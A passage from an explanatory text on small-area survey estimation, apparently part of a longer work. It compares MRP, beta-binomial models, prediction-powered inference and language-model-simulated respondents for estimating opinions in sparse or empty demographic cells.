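| Raking (reweighting the sample to match known totals) | Totals for sex, age and education | 13.0 | 10.9 | 4.7 |
| Regression on age and sex | None | 10.6 | 9.2 | 7.3 |
| Beta-binomial (pulls every cell toward one shared average) | None | 10.2 | 7.5 | 3.3 |
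| MRP | None | 8.8 | 6.5 | 3.0 |
| Simulation as a prior | Simulated answers | 10.3 | 7.8 | 3.6 |
| Simulation with a bias correction | Simulated answers | 8.7 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| Last year's survey as a prior | 2023 survey | 4.6 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| Last year's survey, unchanged | 2023 survey | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

At every sample size, MRP had a smaller error than every other method that used only the current sample. It was still 1.7 points better than the direct estimate with 800 respondents, although Kim had expected the direct estimate to catch up between 200 and 400.

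He also fitted a curve to the direct estimate's errors to find how many respondents it would need to match each of the other methods. With 100 respondents, MRP was as accurate as a direct estimate from about 384, and the corrected K-EXAONE simulation was as accurate as one from about 218. With 50 respondents, MRP and the simulation were almost equally accurate, but the simulation improved little as the sample grew, and with 400 it was less accurate than a direct estimate from the same people. The correction was too simple to remove all of the simulation's bias, even with more data.

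Last year's survey had 9,699 respondents, which helps explain why it looks unbeatable in small samples. When Kim limited it to 800, its error was 5.6 points, compared with 3.0 for MRP using 800 current respondents. The survey also returns to many of the same households each year, so last year's figures share some of the quirks of the current sample used as the benchmark. Figures from a survey with new respondents would probably be somewhat less accurate.

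The ranking was similar when a year was hidden. MRP's error fell from 9.7 points with 50 respondents to 3.8 with 800, while the corrected K-EXAONE simulation's error fell only from 9.5 to 8.4. Reusing the 2024 figures gave an error of about 2.5 points. However, the six main questions leave out the two fastest-growing services. Kim and Cho report that use of generative AI rose from 13.7% to 31.6% between the two surveys, so the previous year's figure would have been off by about 18 points.

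### When the cell is hidden

Hiding the cell removes the direct estimate's only source of information, and the methods then separate much more clearly:

| Method | 50 people | 200 people | 800 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRP with Gemini's answers as a covariate* | 8.3 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| K-EXAONE with a bias correction | 9.5 | 8.4 | 7.9 |
| Strengthened MRP* | 9.9 | 6.1 | 4.2 |
| Gemini with a bias correction | 10.1 | 8.9 | 8.2 |
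| MRP with K-EXAONE's answers as a covariate* | 10.3 | 6.6 | 4.5 |
| MRP | 11.1 | 6.9 | 4.6 |
| Overall average | 13.7 | 12.5 | 12.1 |
| Gemini as a prior | 13.7 | 13.7 | 13.7 |
| K-EXAONE as a prior | 14.4 | 14.4 | 14.4 |

*Added after the main comparison.

Last year's figures again had an error of 3.7 points, but a group that no survey has ever reached has no such figures.

Kim predicted that simulation would beat both MRP and the beta-binomial model on hidden cells. In the 40 comparisons he ran to test this, the statistical models won 22, simulation won 10, and 8 had no winner. All 10 of simulation's wins were against the beta-binomial model, which does not use age or sex and so can only give a hidden cell the shared average.

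The corrected K-EXAONE simulation came closest to beating MRP. With 50 respondents, its error was 1.6 points smaller than MRP's on average, and it was more accurate in 185 of the 200 rounds, just short of the number the rule required. With 400 or more respondents, MRP was clearly more accurate.

Part of the simulation's early lead came from comparing it with a basic version of MRP. A stronger version pulls the estimates for neighbouring age bands towards each other, much as the random walk described earlier does, and lets the effect of age differ between men and women. These changes cut the lead at 50 respondents to about 0.3 points. They made little difference when every cell had respondents, so the basic model is a fair benchmark there, but the stronger version is the right comparison for simulations tested on empty cells.

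### Using simulated answers as a prior

The same simulated answers from Gemini gave errors between 8.3 and 13.7 points, depending only on how Kim combined them with the real answers. The errors were largest when Kim used each cell's simulated share as a *prior*, a starting estimate to be updated with the real answers.

The beta-binomial formula shows why. Let *p*₀ be the simulated share of users in a cell, and let κ (kappa) measure how much the method trusts it. If *y* of the cell's *n* real respondents use the service, then

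estimate = (*y* + κ*p*₀) / (*n* + κ).

The simulation counts as κ extra respondents, of whom a share *p*₀ say yes. Suppose *p*₀ is 60% and κ is 20, so the simulation adds 12 yes answers. If 12 of 30 real respondents (40%) use the service, the estimate is (12 + 12) / (30 + 20) = 48%.

If the cell has no respondents, *y* and *n* are both zero, and the formula becomes κ*p*₀/κ = *p*₀, which is the simulated share. Respondents in other cells can affect only κ, which cancels out, so the estimate is the same with 800 of them as with 50. K-EXAONE's error therefore stayed at 14.4 points, a larger error than giving every cell the overall average produced.

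Using last year's survey as the prior for a hidden cell likewise gave practically the same estimate as leaving last year's figure unchanged. The uncertainty interval can still widen or narrow with κ, but it stays around that figure.

The problem comes from fixing a separate starting value for each cell. MRP also uses priors, but they apply to effects that many cells share, so respondents in other cells can improve the estimate for an empty cell.

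Even in cells with respondents, using K-EXAONE's answers as a prior gave slightly less accurate estimates than the ordinary beta-binomial model at all five sample sizes. The ordinary model pulls each cell's estimate toward a shared average estimated from the sample.

### Correcting the simulation's bias

A *bias correction* estimates the simulation's errors from the cells that have respondents, on the assumption that the errors follow a similar pattern in the hidden cell. Kim fitted a straight line to the simulation's errors by age and subtracted the fitted errors from the simulated shares.

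For example, suppose the simulation overstates use of a service by 20 points among people in their twenties and by 10 among those in their thirties, is right about those in their forties, and understates use by 10 points among those in their fifties. Extending this linear trend implies that it understates use by 20 points among people in their sixties. If the simulated share for a hidden cell of women in their sixties is 35%, the corrected estimate is 55%.

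With 50 respondents, this reduced K-EXAONE's error on hidden cells from 14.4 points to 9.5. Unlike a prior, the correction carries information from one cell to another. (Prediction-powered inference, covered in the next section, is a more general way to correct a model's predictions with real answers.)

The correction is noisy because it is estimated from a small sample. Fifty people spread over 13 cells is about four per cell, and the share of users among four people can easily be off by 25 points. Fitting a line averages out much of this noise, but the rest remains in the corrected estimate. The correction was still worthwhile for a simulation with large errors. But when Kim applied the same kind of correction to last year's survey, which was already accurate, the error on hidden cells rose from 3.7 points to 5.6 with 100 respondents. The correction took 800 respondents to help, and then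 it reduced the error only to 3.3 points.

The straight line was also a poor choice of shape. Kim and Cho had used the data to select among five forms of correction, and about two thirds of the time they selected a curve. When they hid one cell and used 30% of the respondents in the others, roughly 2,400 people, this flexible correction had an error of 5.7 points for K-EXAONE and 6.2 for Gemini, compared with 7.7 and 9.6 for the straight line.

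The later comparison therefore understates how accurate a corrected simulation can be with a large sample. Even with a better correction, simulation would probably not be more accurate than MRP, which had an error of 4.6 points with only 800 respondents. Comparing the two studies is rough, because the earlier one scored all eight questions and the later one scored six.

### Putting the simulation inside MRP

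The most successful approach used the simulated share as a *covariate*, which means treating it as one more predictor in the regression. Kim's model was

logit(share) = α + β(sex) + *u*(age band) + γ × (*s* − average *s*),

where *s* is the logit of the simulated share for the cell. The first three terms are ordinary MRP. The coefficient γ (gamma) sets how far the estimates follow the simulation, and the model learns it from the cells that have respondents. For a hidden cell, the simulated share is still available, so the model can apply what it has learned there.

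Suppose the simulation puts use of a service at 80% in one cell and 20% in another, with an average of 50%, and the model's other terms are zero. If γ is 0.5, the model halves each cell's distance from the average on the logit scale and predicts 67% and 33%. The simulation can therefore exaggerate the difference between young and old and still be useful, if its pattern is roughly right. If the simulation is too high by the same amount on the logit scale in every cell, subtracting the average removes the error. If its pattern is useless, γ should be near zero, which leaves ordinary MRP.

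On hidden cells, adding Gemini's answers reduced MRP's error by 2.75 points with 50 respondents and 0.9 with 800. The improvement passed the test for a consistent win at every sample size and exceeded 1 point with up to 400 respondents. MRP with Gemini's answers also beat the strengthened MRP, by 1.5 points at 50 respondents and 1.1 at 100. K-EXAONE's answers helped much less. They reduced basic MRP's error by 0.8 points at 50 respondents, but the strengthened MRP did slightly better without them.

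Gemini made the better covariate, which is surprising because K-EXAONE had been more accurate with a bias correction. The correction works on the simulated percentages, whereas the covariate uses only the pattern of differences between cells. A model's accuracy as a stand-alone simulator is therefore a poor guide to which model to use in MRP. At 50 respondents, choosing K-EXAONE instead of Gemini would have lost about two thirds of the improvement. A researcher could compare the two models by hiding cells that do have respondents, but with a sample of 50 the comparison would be very noisy.

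These results need repeating on new data because Kim designed the combined model after seeing how the other methods had done on the same cells. However, he chose its settings using artificial data before running it on the survey, which left him less room to adjust it until it beat the other methods. The combined model was not consistently worse than basic MRP in any condition, so trying it seems to carry little risk beyond the cost of the simulation.

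### The missing teenagers

The personas included nobody under nineteen, so they left out most of the survey's teenagers. MRP, by contrast, could still use the answers of teenage boys when teenage girls were the hidden cell.

The two teenage cells affected the results considerably. With 50 respondents, leaving them out increased the corrected K-EXAONE simulation's lead over basic MRP from 1.6 to 2.5 points, enough to count as a win under the rule. Against the strengthened MRP, the lead was only 1.0 point and no longer consistent.

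In the earlier study, Kim and Cho compared the corrected simulations with a simple regression on age and sex. Leaving out the same two teenage cells made simulation look worse by comparison. With those cells included, Gemini's error on hidden cells was 6.2 points and the regression's was 8.6. Without them, Gemini's error rose to 6.7 and the regression's fell to about 6.2, because the teenage cells were hard for the regression but not for the corrected Gemini simulation. K-EXAONE had a lower error than the regression either way.

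With only 14 cells, removing two can change which method performs better. A researcher can reasonably remove cells that a source of personas does not cover, but should choose them from the source's documentation before seeing any errors.

### Intervals that were too narrow

Kim checked the 95% intervals from MRP, the beta-binomial model and the simulations used as priors. With all eight questions included, no method's intervals contained the true value 95% of the time.

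| Intervals | Condition | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| MRP | Nothing hidden | 86% with 50 people, 82% with 800 |
| MRP | Year hidden | 69% with 50 people, 52% with 800 |
| K-EXAONE as a prior | Nothing hidden | 85% to 91% |
| Gemini as a prior | Nothing hidden | 62% to 79% |
| Gemini as a prior | Cell hidden | 53% to 56% |
| MRP with simulated answers as a covariate | Nothing hidden | 80% to 89% |

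MRP's coverage got worse as the sample grew in all three conditions because, as in the earlier example of high earners, the intervals narrowed around biased estimates. When the year was hidden, the model also could not account for change between 2024 and 2025. With 800 respondents from the previous year, the average error would have been small by the standards of these tests, but the intervals would have missed the true value nearly half the time.

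The failures were concentrated in services that almost everyone or almost no one in a cell used. With 100 respondents, MRP's intervals contained the true share 68% of the time in the quarter of cases with shares closest to 0% or 100%, and between 92% and 96% of the time in the middle half of cases. Part of the shortfall may arise because MRP used unweighted answers but was scored against weighted shares, though Kim did not establish how much.

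The choice of language model also affected the intervals far more than the estimates. Gemini and K-EXAONE had average errors less than a point apart when used as priors for hidden cells, but Gemini's intervals missed much more often in cells with respondents.

### The largest error in any cell

A method with a large average error can still have a smaller worst error than other methods. On hidden cells, K-EXAONE as a prior had the largest average error of any method in the original comparison. But with 50 respondents, the worst error for a simulation used as a prior was 42 points, compared with 50 for MRP and 67 for the direct estimate, which uses the sample's overall average when a cell is empty.

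This is because the simulated shares don't depend on which 50 people are in the sample. MRP can extrapolate badly from an unlucky sample, while the simulation makes the same errors every time. Those errors have no guaranteed limit, since a simulation that was wrong by 60 points in some cell would stay wrong by 60 points. An error of 42 points is also too large for almost any purpose, so this is a weak argument for using the simulation.

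### Other comparisons with real-data methods

The earlier Korean study also tested corrected simulations in cells that had respondents. With about 80 real respondents in total, Kim and Cho found errors of 9.3 points for Gemini and 8.5 for K-EXAONE, compared with 10.1 for the best method that used only real answers. A partial-pooling estimate became more accurate than Gemini at between 250 and 430 respondents, and more accurate than K-EXAONE at between 430 and 860. Without any correction, both simulations were less accurate than giving every cell the overall average.

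Researchers at Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, tried applying MRP to simulated answers. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* reports that Andrew Gordon and his colleagues surveyed 996 Americans about politics and consumer topics, then simulated them in several ways. Simulating each person from demographic traits produced about three times the error of asking the model for the public's overall distribution of answers. Asking the model for a distribution of answers for each persona, instead of a single answer, cut the error by 35% to 48%.

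MRP did not remove the remaining error, which fits the earlier point that weighting can't correct wrong predictions. A second sample of real people was more accurate than any of the simulations. Prolific has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and the study covered national results, not hidden groups. Still, the study shows why the order of the two steps matters. In Korea, the simulation was an input to a model fitted to real answers, and those answers determined how much the simulation counted.

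The best case for language models comes from a German study, *Learning from Convenience Samples* (Holtdirk, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2025). The study fine-tuned small Llama models on an unrepresentative part of an election survey and used them to predict how the whole electorate had voted in 2017. One training set contained only students, another only residents of the eastern state of Thuringia, and another only unemployed people. This is a much harder test than hiding one cell, because nearly everyone in the target population is missing from the training data.

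When trained on students, the conventional methods predicted vote shares that differed from the real ones by a total variation distance of roughly 30% to 35%. The fine-tuned models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did considerably better. With Thuringians, both kinds of method were about equally accurate. With the unemployed, who were 2% of the survey, fine-tuning no longer helped, and GPT-4o, which had no training on the survey, did slightly better than every other method. Given a large random sample, the fine-tuned models and the conventional methods were about equally good.

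The language models may have had an advantage from information about German voters that students' answers could not reveal. Their training data may also have included the 2017 election results. Holtdirk and colleagues think memorisation was limited, because models without fine-tuning predicted the vote shares badly. The study did not include MRP, and it scored predictions for the whole electorate, not for small groups.

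### How far the Korean results carry over to opinion

Media use is unusually easy to predict from age, which helps explain why MRP did so well with so few respondents. Political views may depend much less on the traits in the model. In the Taiwanese election survey described earlier, Ku and colleagues found that a regression on demographic traits predicted answers hardly better than always choosing the most common one. On questions like these, both MRP and simulation have less room to improve on the overall average.

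Sex and age are also simpler than the combinations that make a group rare. The Korean comparison included no ethnic or religious minorities, and even the smallest cells were close to 3% of the sample. The simulation helped MRP because its answers contained information about differences between cells that 50 respondents could not supply. Simulated answers may not contain that information for Black Republicans. In the tests on Pew data, models usually answered as if a persona had only one of its traits. If a model gives Black Republicans the same answers as other Republicans, its simulated share reflects only the effect of party, which MRP can already estimate from thousands of Republicans.

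Kim also hid only one cell at a time, so the data available to MRP could still include people of the same age and the other sex. If he had hidden a whole age band, a simulated covariate could have helped more, since it would have been the only source of information specific to that age. It could also have done more harm, because no respondents of that age would have been left to reveal its errors. Gemini's uncorrected figure for streaming video among people in their sixties, for example, was 64 points too low.

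Finally, the comparison used a single set of simulated answers from each model for each year, and a different set might have changed the results. When Kim and Cho asked Gemini the same questions in random order, the simulated share of people with paid subscriptions rose from 40% to 50%, further from the survey's 23%. The comparison's 200 samples varied only the real respondents, so they don't measure how much the simulation's usefulness depends on choices such as question order.

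## Correcting simulated answers with a few real ones

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced *prediction-powered inference* (PPI) in 2023. It resembles the bias correction Kim applied to the Korean simulations, but it works within a single group. It compares simulated and real answers person by person, so the group must have at least a few real respondents. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *No Free Lunch* that survey statisticians already knew the formula under the name *difference estimator*.

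### The estimator and its variance

Suppose 30 Black Republicans over 65 answer a yes-or-no question about a policy, and 40% of them favour it. A researcher also has a language model answer as each of these 30 people, using a description of the person, and as 10,000 other members of the group. The calculation has three steps:

1. Average the simulated answers over the 10,000 people. Suppose this gives 65% support.
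2. Average the simulated answers for the 30 respondents and compare the result with their real answers. If simulated support is 60%, the model overstates their support by 20 points.
3. Subtract this error from the large simulated average, which gives 65 − 20 = 45%.

Write *S* for the simulated average over many people, *s* for the simulated average over the real respondents, and *y* for the respondents' real average. Then

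estimate = *S* − (*s* − *y*) = *y* + (*S* − *s*).

Any bias that the model has for everyone in the group shifts *S* and *s* equally, so it cancels, leaving only an adjustment for an unlucky sample. The model predicts 5 points more support in the whole group than among these 30 people, which suggests that the sample contains too few supporters. PPI therefore raises the direct estimate from 40% to 45%.

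This adjustment can also make the estimate worse. Let *Y* be a person's real answer and *F* the simulated one. With unlimited simulated answers and *n* real respondents, the variance of the estimate is

[Var(*Y*) + Var(*F*) − 2 Cov(*Y*, *F*)] / *n*,

compared with Var(*Y*)/*n* for the direct estimate. PPI is therefore more precise only if the covariance is more than half the variance of the simulated answers. If real and simulated answers vary equally, their correlation has to exceed 0.5. At a correlation of 0.3, with both sets of answers evenly split, the variance per respondent rises from 0.25 to 0.35, and 30 respondents become worth only 21.

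Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, tested basic PPI on 68 questions from the Twin-2K-500 dataset of digital twins. It gave no real improvement on 58 of the questions, and on 37 of those 58 it was less precise than using the real answers alone.

An improved version, PPI++, multiplies the adjustment by a weight λ (lambda) between 0 and 1:

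estimate = *y* + λ(*S* − *s*).

The best weight is Cov(*Y*, *F*)/Var(*F*). If that falls between 0 and 1, the variance is Var(*Y*)(1 − ρ²)/*n*, where ρ (rho) is the correlation between real and simulated answers. The *n* respondents are then worth *n*/(1 − ρ²) respondents without a simulation. For 30 respondents from an evenly divided group, this gives:

| Correlation within the cell | 30 respondents are worth | 95% margin of error |
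|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 17.9 points |
| 0.3 | 33 | 17.1 points |
| 0.5 | 40 | 15.5 points |
| 0.7 | 59 | 12.8 points |
| 0.9 | 158 | 7.8 points |

No number of simulated answers can improve on these figures. A correlation of 0.3 is fairly optimistic, since the digital twins described earlier correlated on average at only about 0.2 with the people they imitated.

Researchers can use the same formula to plan a survey that combines real and simulated respondents, which Broska, Howes and van Loon call a *mixed subjects design*. At a correlation of 0.3, free and unlimited simulation would reduce the number of real respondents needed by 9%.

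### Why describing only the cell gains nothing

Only the correlation within the cell matters. If the prompt describes each person only as a Black Republican over 65, the model's predictions can't vary from person to person. *S* and *s* are then equal, so the PPI estimate equals the direct estimate, whether the model predicts 5% support or 95%.

Random differences between the model's replies don't help, because they are unrelated to the real people's answers, so the best weight is still zero. Basic PPI, which always uses a weight of 1, would make the estimate less precise here. If the random replies were evenly split, they would double the variance, and 30 respondents would give only as much precision as 15.

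Gligorić's *Valid Survey Response Simulations* describes combining 100 Americans' reports of what they had eaten with 10,000 simulated reports, which increased the effective sample size by about 15%. But that was for a whole population, where a model can use differences in age, sex and weight. Among women with the same profile (aged 66 to 70, 60 to 70 kg, non-Hispanic White, no special diet), real energy intake varied widely, and the models could not tell the women apart.

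Simulated answers can improve the estimate for a cell only if the researcher gives the model information that differs between the cell's members and helps predict their answers. For Black Republicans over 65, this could include education, churchgoing and answers to other political questions. The researcher also needs this information for many members who have not answered the new question. A two-hour interview may improve predictions considerably, but a researcher who interviews only the 30 respondents has no other members to simulate for the large average.

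The most practical source of people to simulate is a larger survey that has already asked the group about other things. Suppose it includes 400 members of the group, and a random 30 of them answer the new question. The model can use the earlier answers to simulate how all 400 would answer it. If the simulated answers have a correlation of 0.5 with the real ones, the combined estimate is about as precise as one from 39 real respondents, and an unlimited pool would improve it only slightly.

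Invented personas are riskier because their traits must be distributed as they are in the real group. If too many of them are regular churchgoers and this raises *S* by 10 points, a weight of 0.5 makes the estimate 5 points too high. Adding real respondents would not remove this bias.

### Estimating the weight from a small sample

The figure of 33 holds only if the researcher knows the best weight. In practice, the researcher usually has to calculate both the estimate and the weight from the same 30 people. Mani and colleagues show that PPI++ can do worse than the direct estimate unless the sample is large, despite its reputation for never doing so.

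For normally distributed answers, they calculate that PPI++ helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2), or 0.19 with 30 respondents. At a correlation of 0.3, the 30 respondents are worth about 32 instead of 33. Using the same people to choose the weight and compute the estimate also tends to make the interval too narrow. The usual remedy, *cross-fitting*, estimates the weight from one half of the sample and applies it to the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the results. This raises the required correlation to 1/√(*n*/2 − 2), or 0.28, and leaves the 30 respondents worth about 30.4.

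Fixing the weight in advance avoids this problem. Any fixed weight keeps the estimate unbiased, so a researcher could take the weight from earlier questions or larger cells. A poor choice would only make the estimate less precise.

### Correction compared with fine-tuning

A researcher with a small pilot survey could also put the real answers in the prompt or use them to fine-tune the model. In *Beyond the Mean*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared these options using a 2020 survey in which 1,466 South Koreans rated the accuracy of 18 false and 18 true claims about COVID-19. They used 74 randomly chosen respondents as the pilot and the other 1,392 as the test. They gave the model a description of each person that included attitudes and news habits as well as demographic traits.

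The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 (not accurate at all) to 4 (very accurate), before and after a PPI correction. The real averages were 2.04 for false claims and 3.13 for true ones.

| Method | False claims | True claims |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt without examples, all claims at once | 1.77 → 2.12 | 3.45 → 3.08 |
| Prompt without examples, one claim at a time | 2.01 → 2.12 | 2.98 → 3.08 |
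| Prompt with five pilot respondents, all claims at once | 2.06 → 2.11 | 3.28 → 3.09 |
| Prompt with five pilot respondents, one claim at a time | 2.02 → 2.11 | 3.13 → 3.07 |
| Fine-tuned to write its answers | 1.57 → 1.58 | 3.21 → 3.19 |
| Fine-tuned with an added classifier | 2.01 → 2.03 | 3.23 → 3.21 |

The correction greatly improved the least accurate simulation but made the most accurate one worse. The corrected averages were nearly the same for all four prompting methods, probably because they are close to the pilot's own averages. Correcting a simulation replaces its bias with the sampling error of a 74-person sample, which helps only when the bias is larger than that error.

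Correction failed for the fine-tuned models because they had trained on the same pilot answers that were used to correct them. A model that has memorised those answers appears to have no error on them, so there is nothing to subtract. The first fine-tuned model rated false claims almost half a point too low, but the correction moved its average by only 0.01. Using some pilot respondents for fine-tuning and others for the correction would avoid this, but would leave fewer people for each.

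The fine-tuned model with a classifier was the best at reproducing how people varied in their ability to distinguish true claims from false ones. Its correlation with individuals' scores was 0.37 across the whole test sample, but only 0.29 among independents, 0.22 among liberals and 0.17 among conservatives. Some drop is expected, because political orientation can't help distinguish people who share it. At a correlation of 0.37, combining simulated answers with 30 real respondents would give about the same precision as 35 real respondents, while at 0.17 it would give the precision of 31. The correlation for conservatives is uncertain, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.31. These groups are also still much broader than a group defined by three traits.

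### Dividing real respondents among questions

When a survey has many questions, its designers can ask more people the questions that simulation helps with least. A question's *rectification difficulty*, as Ye and Yoganarasimhan call it, is the variance left after the best correction, usually Var(*Y*)(1 − ρ²). If all questions are equally important and cost the same to ask, the number of respondents for each should be proportional to the square root of its difficulty.

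For example, suppose opinion is evenly divided on two questions, and the simulation's correlation with real answers is 0 on one and 0.8 on the other. Their difficulties are 0.25 and 0.09, with square roots of 0.5 and 0.3, so the best split of 160 responses is 100 to 60. Compared with an equal split, this reduces the average squared error by about 6%.

Ye and Yoganarasimhan tested the rule on the 68 twin questions and on 133 questions from the 2024 Cooperative Election Study, for which Gemini 2.5 Flash simulated the respondents. They treated the full set of real answers as the truth and repeatedly drew small samples from it. A new question's difficulty isn't known in advance, so they predicted it from the wording, using a model trained on other questions. The table shows how much each approach reduced mean squared error compared with direct estimates that used the same number of people for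 every question.

| Approach | Twin questions | Election study |
|---|---|---|
| PPI++, equal numbers per question | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| PPI++, numbers based on predicted difficulty | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| PPI++, numbers based on actual difficulty | 14.5% | 17.1% |

Most of the gain came from deciding where to use real people, and very little came from the simulated answers. On 40 of the election questions, the best weight for the simulation was zero, including the 2024 presidential vote, where Gemini gave nearly the same answer for every respondent.

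The gains would probably be smaller for a rare cell. Gemini's prompts included race, party registration and age, which hardly vary among Black Republicans over 65. Finding members of the group is also the main expense. Once a member has agreed to take part, another question costs little, so asking fewer people an easy question doesn't save much.

### Intervals from simulated answers alone

PPI requires real answers to the question of interest. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) instead uses real answers to similar questions to decide how far to trust a simulation on a new one. Its method limits the number of simulated answers so that the confidence interval doesn't become too narrow. In one of the paper's examples, true support is 40% and simulated support is 60%, and the interval misses the true value with about 18 or more simulated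 answers.

For each earlier question, the researcher calculates intervals from the first 1, 2, 3 and so on simulated answers, and widens them all by a fixed factor. The researcher then chooses the largest number of answers for which the intervals miss the real survey average on no more than 2.5% of questions, provided every smaller number also meets that limit. The limit is 2.5% instead of 5% because the survey average is an estimate. When an interval misses the true value, sampling error moves the survey average toward the interval about half the time, which can hide the miss.

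Dividing the chosen number by the square of the widening factor gives the number of real people the simulation is worth. Huang and colleagues tested eight models on 385 Pew opinion questions, each with at least 400 real responses, and 412 school mathematics questions. The best model on the opinion questions, GPT-4o, was worth about 58 people. On the mathematics questions, no model was worth more than about 20 students. A random sample of 58 people has a margin of error of about 13 points on an evenly divided yes-or-no question, so even the best result would be too imprecise for most polls.

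The intervals' 95% coverage is an average over questions drawn at random from the same collection. If the intervals failed on every question about race, and those were 5% of the collection, the guarantee could still hold. The proven coverage is also lower than 95% when the number of earlier questions is limited. Huang and colleagues used three fifths of the opinion questions to choose the number of simulated answers. With that many questions, their theorem guarantees only about 86% coverage, although coverage in their tests was close to the target or better.

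### From an average guarantee to a particular cell

A PPI interval's guarantee covers one question and one group at a time. If a researcher repeatedly drew random samples from the group, about 95% of the intervals would contain its true average, provided the samples were large enough. The guarantee applies to Black Republicans over 65 if the real respondents are a random sample of them. It doesn't cover nonresponse bias, because PPI corrects the simulation toward the views of people who answer surveys.

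It also doesn't apply to a small cell when the correction comes from the whole population. Suppose a simulation overstates support by 5 points among 98% of people and understates it by 20 points in a cell containing the other 2%. The average error is 0.98 × 5 − 0.02 × 20 = 4.5 points. Subtracting 4.5 points from every estimate makes the national estimate right but increases the cell's error from 20 points to 24.5.

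Averaging over cells instead of questions has a similar weakness. If intervals contain the truth 99% of the time in 95 common cells and 19% of the time in five rare ones, their average coverage is 95%. A new cell drawn at random from the same mixture has a 95% chance of being covered, but that figure does not apply to a group chosen because it is unusual.

*Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) shows that sharing one correction among related questions or groups biases the estimates when the model's errors differ between them. The paper's alternative uses the other groups only to learn how simulated answers translate into real ones, then corrects the remaining error with the target group's own respondents. In large samples, this improves on PPI++ only if the relationship is curved, for example if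 simulated figures of 70% and 90% both correspond to real support of about 60%, because PPI++ already handles a simple rescaling through its weight λ. The guarantee still requires real respondents from the target group.

Other methods learn a correction from past data but don't guarantee a valid interval. Jiang and Liu (2026), in *LLM human response alignment via multi-sample debiasing*, train a separate model to predict real answers from many repeated simulated answers instead of just one. This reduced the error in predicting a population's average answer by up to 58% on their benchmarks. But they offer no guarantee for a finite sample, and a good average result would not establish accuracy for a rare demographic group.

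Carrying a correction to a cell with no respondents requires an assumption about the simulation's error there. The simplest is that the error is the same in every cell. A weaker assumption is that it follows a pattern across traits, like the straight line by age in the Korean study, plus a departure peculiar to each cell:

error in a cell = error predicted from its traits + departure.

Respondents in other cells can show how the model's errors vary with people's traits and how far cells usually depart from that pattern, but not how far the empty cell departs from it. If departures have a standard deviation of 8 points, a 95% interval for the empty cell extends about 16 points either side of the corrected estimate, even if the pattern is known perfectly. In the earlier partial-pooling example, true opinion departed from the regression's prediction by only 5 points, which gives an interval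 of about 10 points either side, so the regression would be the better choice. A corrected simulation is more accurate than a regression only if people's traits predict the model's errors more accurately than they predict opinions.

The interval also assumes that the empty cell's departure is similar to those of the cells used to calculate the interval. This may not hold, because language models tend to follow only one trait. Suppose a model's estimates are right for Black Americans as a whole and for Republicans as a whole, but it answers for Black Republicans as it would for any Republican. If it estimates their support at 25% and the true figure is 45%, it is off by 20 points, but a correction learned from the two larger groups would be zero.

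## Judging estimates for groups with no possible respondents

Correcting a simulation requires real answers, either from the group itself or from groups where the simulation makes similar errors. A survey that recruits by post never reaches people with no address, but they do have opinions, so an estimate for them is right or wrong today, even if nobody can find out which. There will be no people over 65 who used social media as teenagers until around the middle of the century, so it isn't obvious what an estimate of their opinions should match.

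### What known totals allow

Suppose 60% of a group agrees with a policy and a cell makes up 5% of that group. Out of 1,000 people, 600 agree and 50 belong to the cell. All 50 could be among the 600 who agree or among the 400 who don't, so the share of the cell that agrees can be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

Duncan and Davis published the general rule in 1953, and King, Rosen and Tanner (2004), in *Information in Ecological Inference*, explain how it works. If *T* is the share of the larger group that agrees and *X* is the cell's share of that group, then

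lowest possible share = (*T* − (1 − *X*)) / *X*, or 0 if that is negative

highest possible share = *T* / *X*, or 1 if that is greater than 1.

If a cell makes up 5% of a larger group, the group's total narrows the possible range for the cell only when more than 95% or fewer than 5% of the group agrees. If 97% agree, the 3% who don't could fill at most three fifths of the cell, so at least 40% of the cell agrees. The total can narrow the range more for larger cells. In one electoral precinct that King and colleagues describe, 88% of adults were Black and turnout was 19%. Black turnout had to be between about 7% and 21%, but White turnout could have been anywhere from 0% to 100%.

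A cell belongs to several larger groups, so a researcher can calculate its range of possible values from each group's total and keep the overlap. If Black Republicans are 10% of Black Americans and 95% of Black Americans agree with a statement, at least half of Black Republicans must agree, however many Republicans do overall. Survey questions rarely produce totals this lopsided.

The total also has to include the cell, which rules out totals from a survey that missed it. A referendum result, for example, might include people with no address. If 60% of all voters agreed, and a survey of the other 95% found 59% agreement, subtraction would give (60 − 0.95 × 59) / 0.05 = 79% for the missing 5%. But if the survey's figure was one point too low and should have been 60%, the estimate for the missing group falls by 19 points, to 60%.

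Every narrower answer depends on an assumption. Assuming that the cell matches the larger group gives 60%, and assuming that it differs by at most 10 points gives 50% to 70%. Another approach, formalised by Leo Goodman in 1953, compares areas where the cell is more and less common. It assumes that neither members' views nor other people's views vary with how common the cell is in their area. If agreement is 60% in areas with no members and 61% in areas where they make up 5% of the population, the implied agreement among members is 80%. If the second figure is 63% instead, the implied agreement is 120%. King and colleagues report that impossible results like this are common in practice.

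### How much the answer depends on the model

Goodman's method is unreliable for rare groups because it uses areas where a group is a few percent of the population to predict an area where it is everyone. King and Zeng (2006) study this kind of problem in general in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, and define *model dependence* as the difference between the predictions of two plausible models that fit about equally well where there are plenty of data. In the earlier empty-cell example, the estimate ranged from 43% to 55%, depending on the scale and on whether the model included an interaction. If the available respondents can't show which model is right, the estimate has a model dependence of up to 12 points.

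King and Zeng prove that the potential disagreement grows with distance from the data:

largest possible difference ≈ (*L*₁ + *L*₂) × distance,

where *L*₁ and *L*₂ are the steepest rates at which the two models' predictions can change. If neither model can change by more than 1 point per year of age, they can be at most 20 points apart ten years beyond the data. They may be much closer, but nothing in the data guarantees it.

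An ordinary confidence interval leaves out uncertainty about the model because it assumes that the model is correct. A regression on American data can predict how far a president's approval would fall if inflation rose by 2 percentage points, and the same formula will also produce a figure for a rise of 200 points. Searching for a better model doesn't help, because there are no observations at 200 points to test it against.

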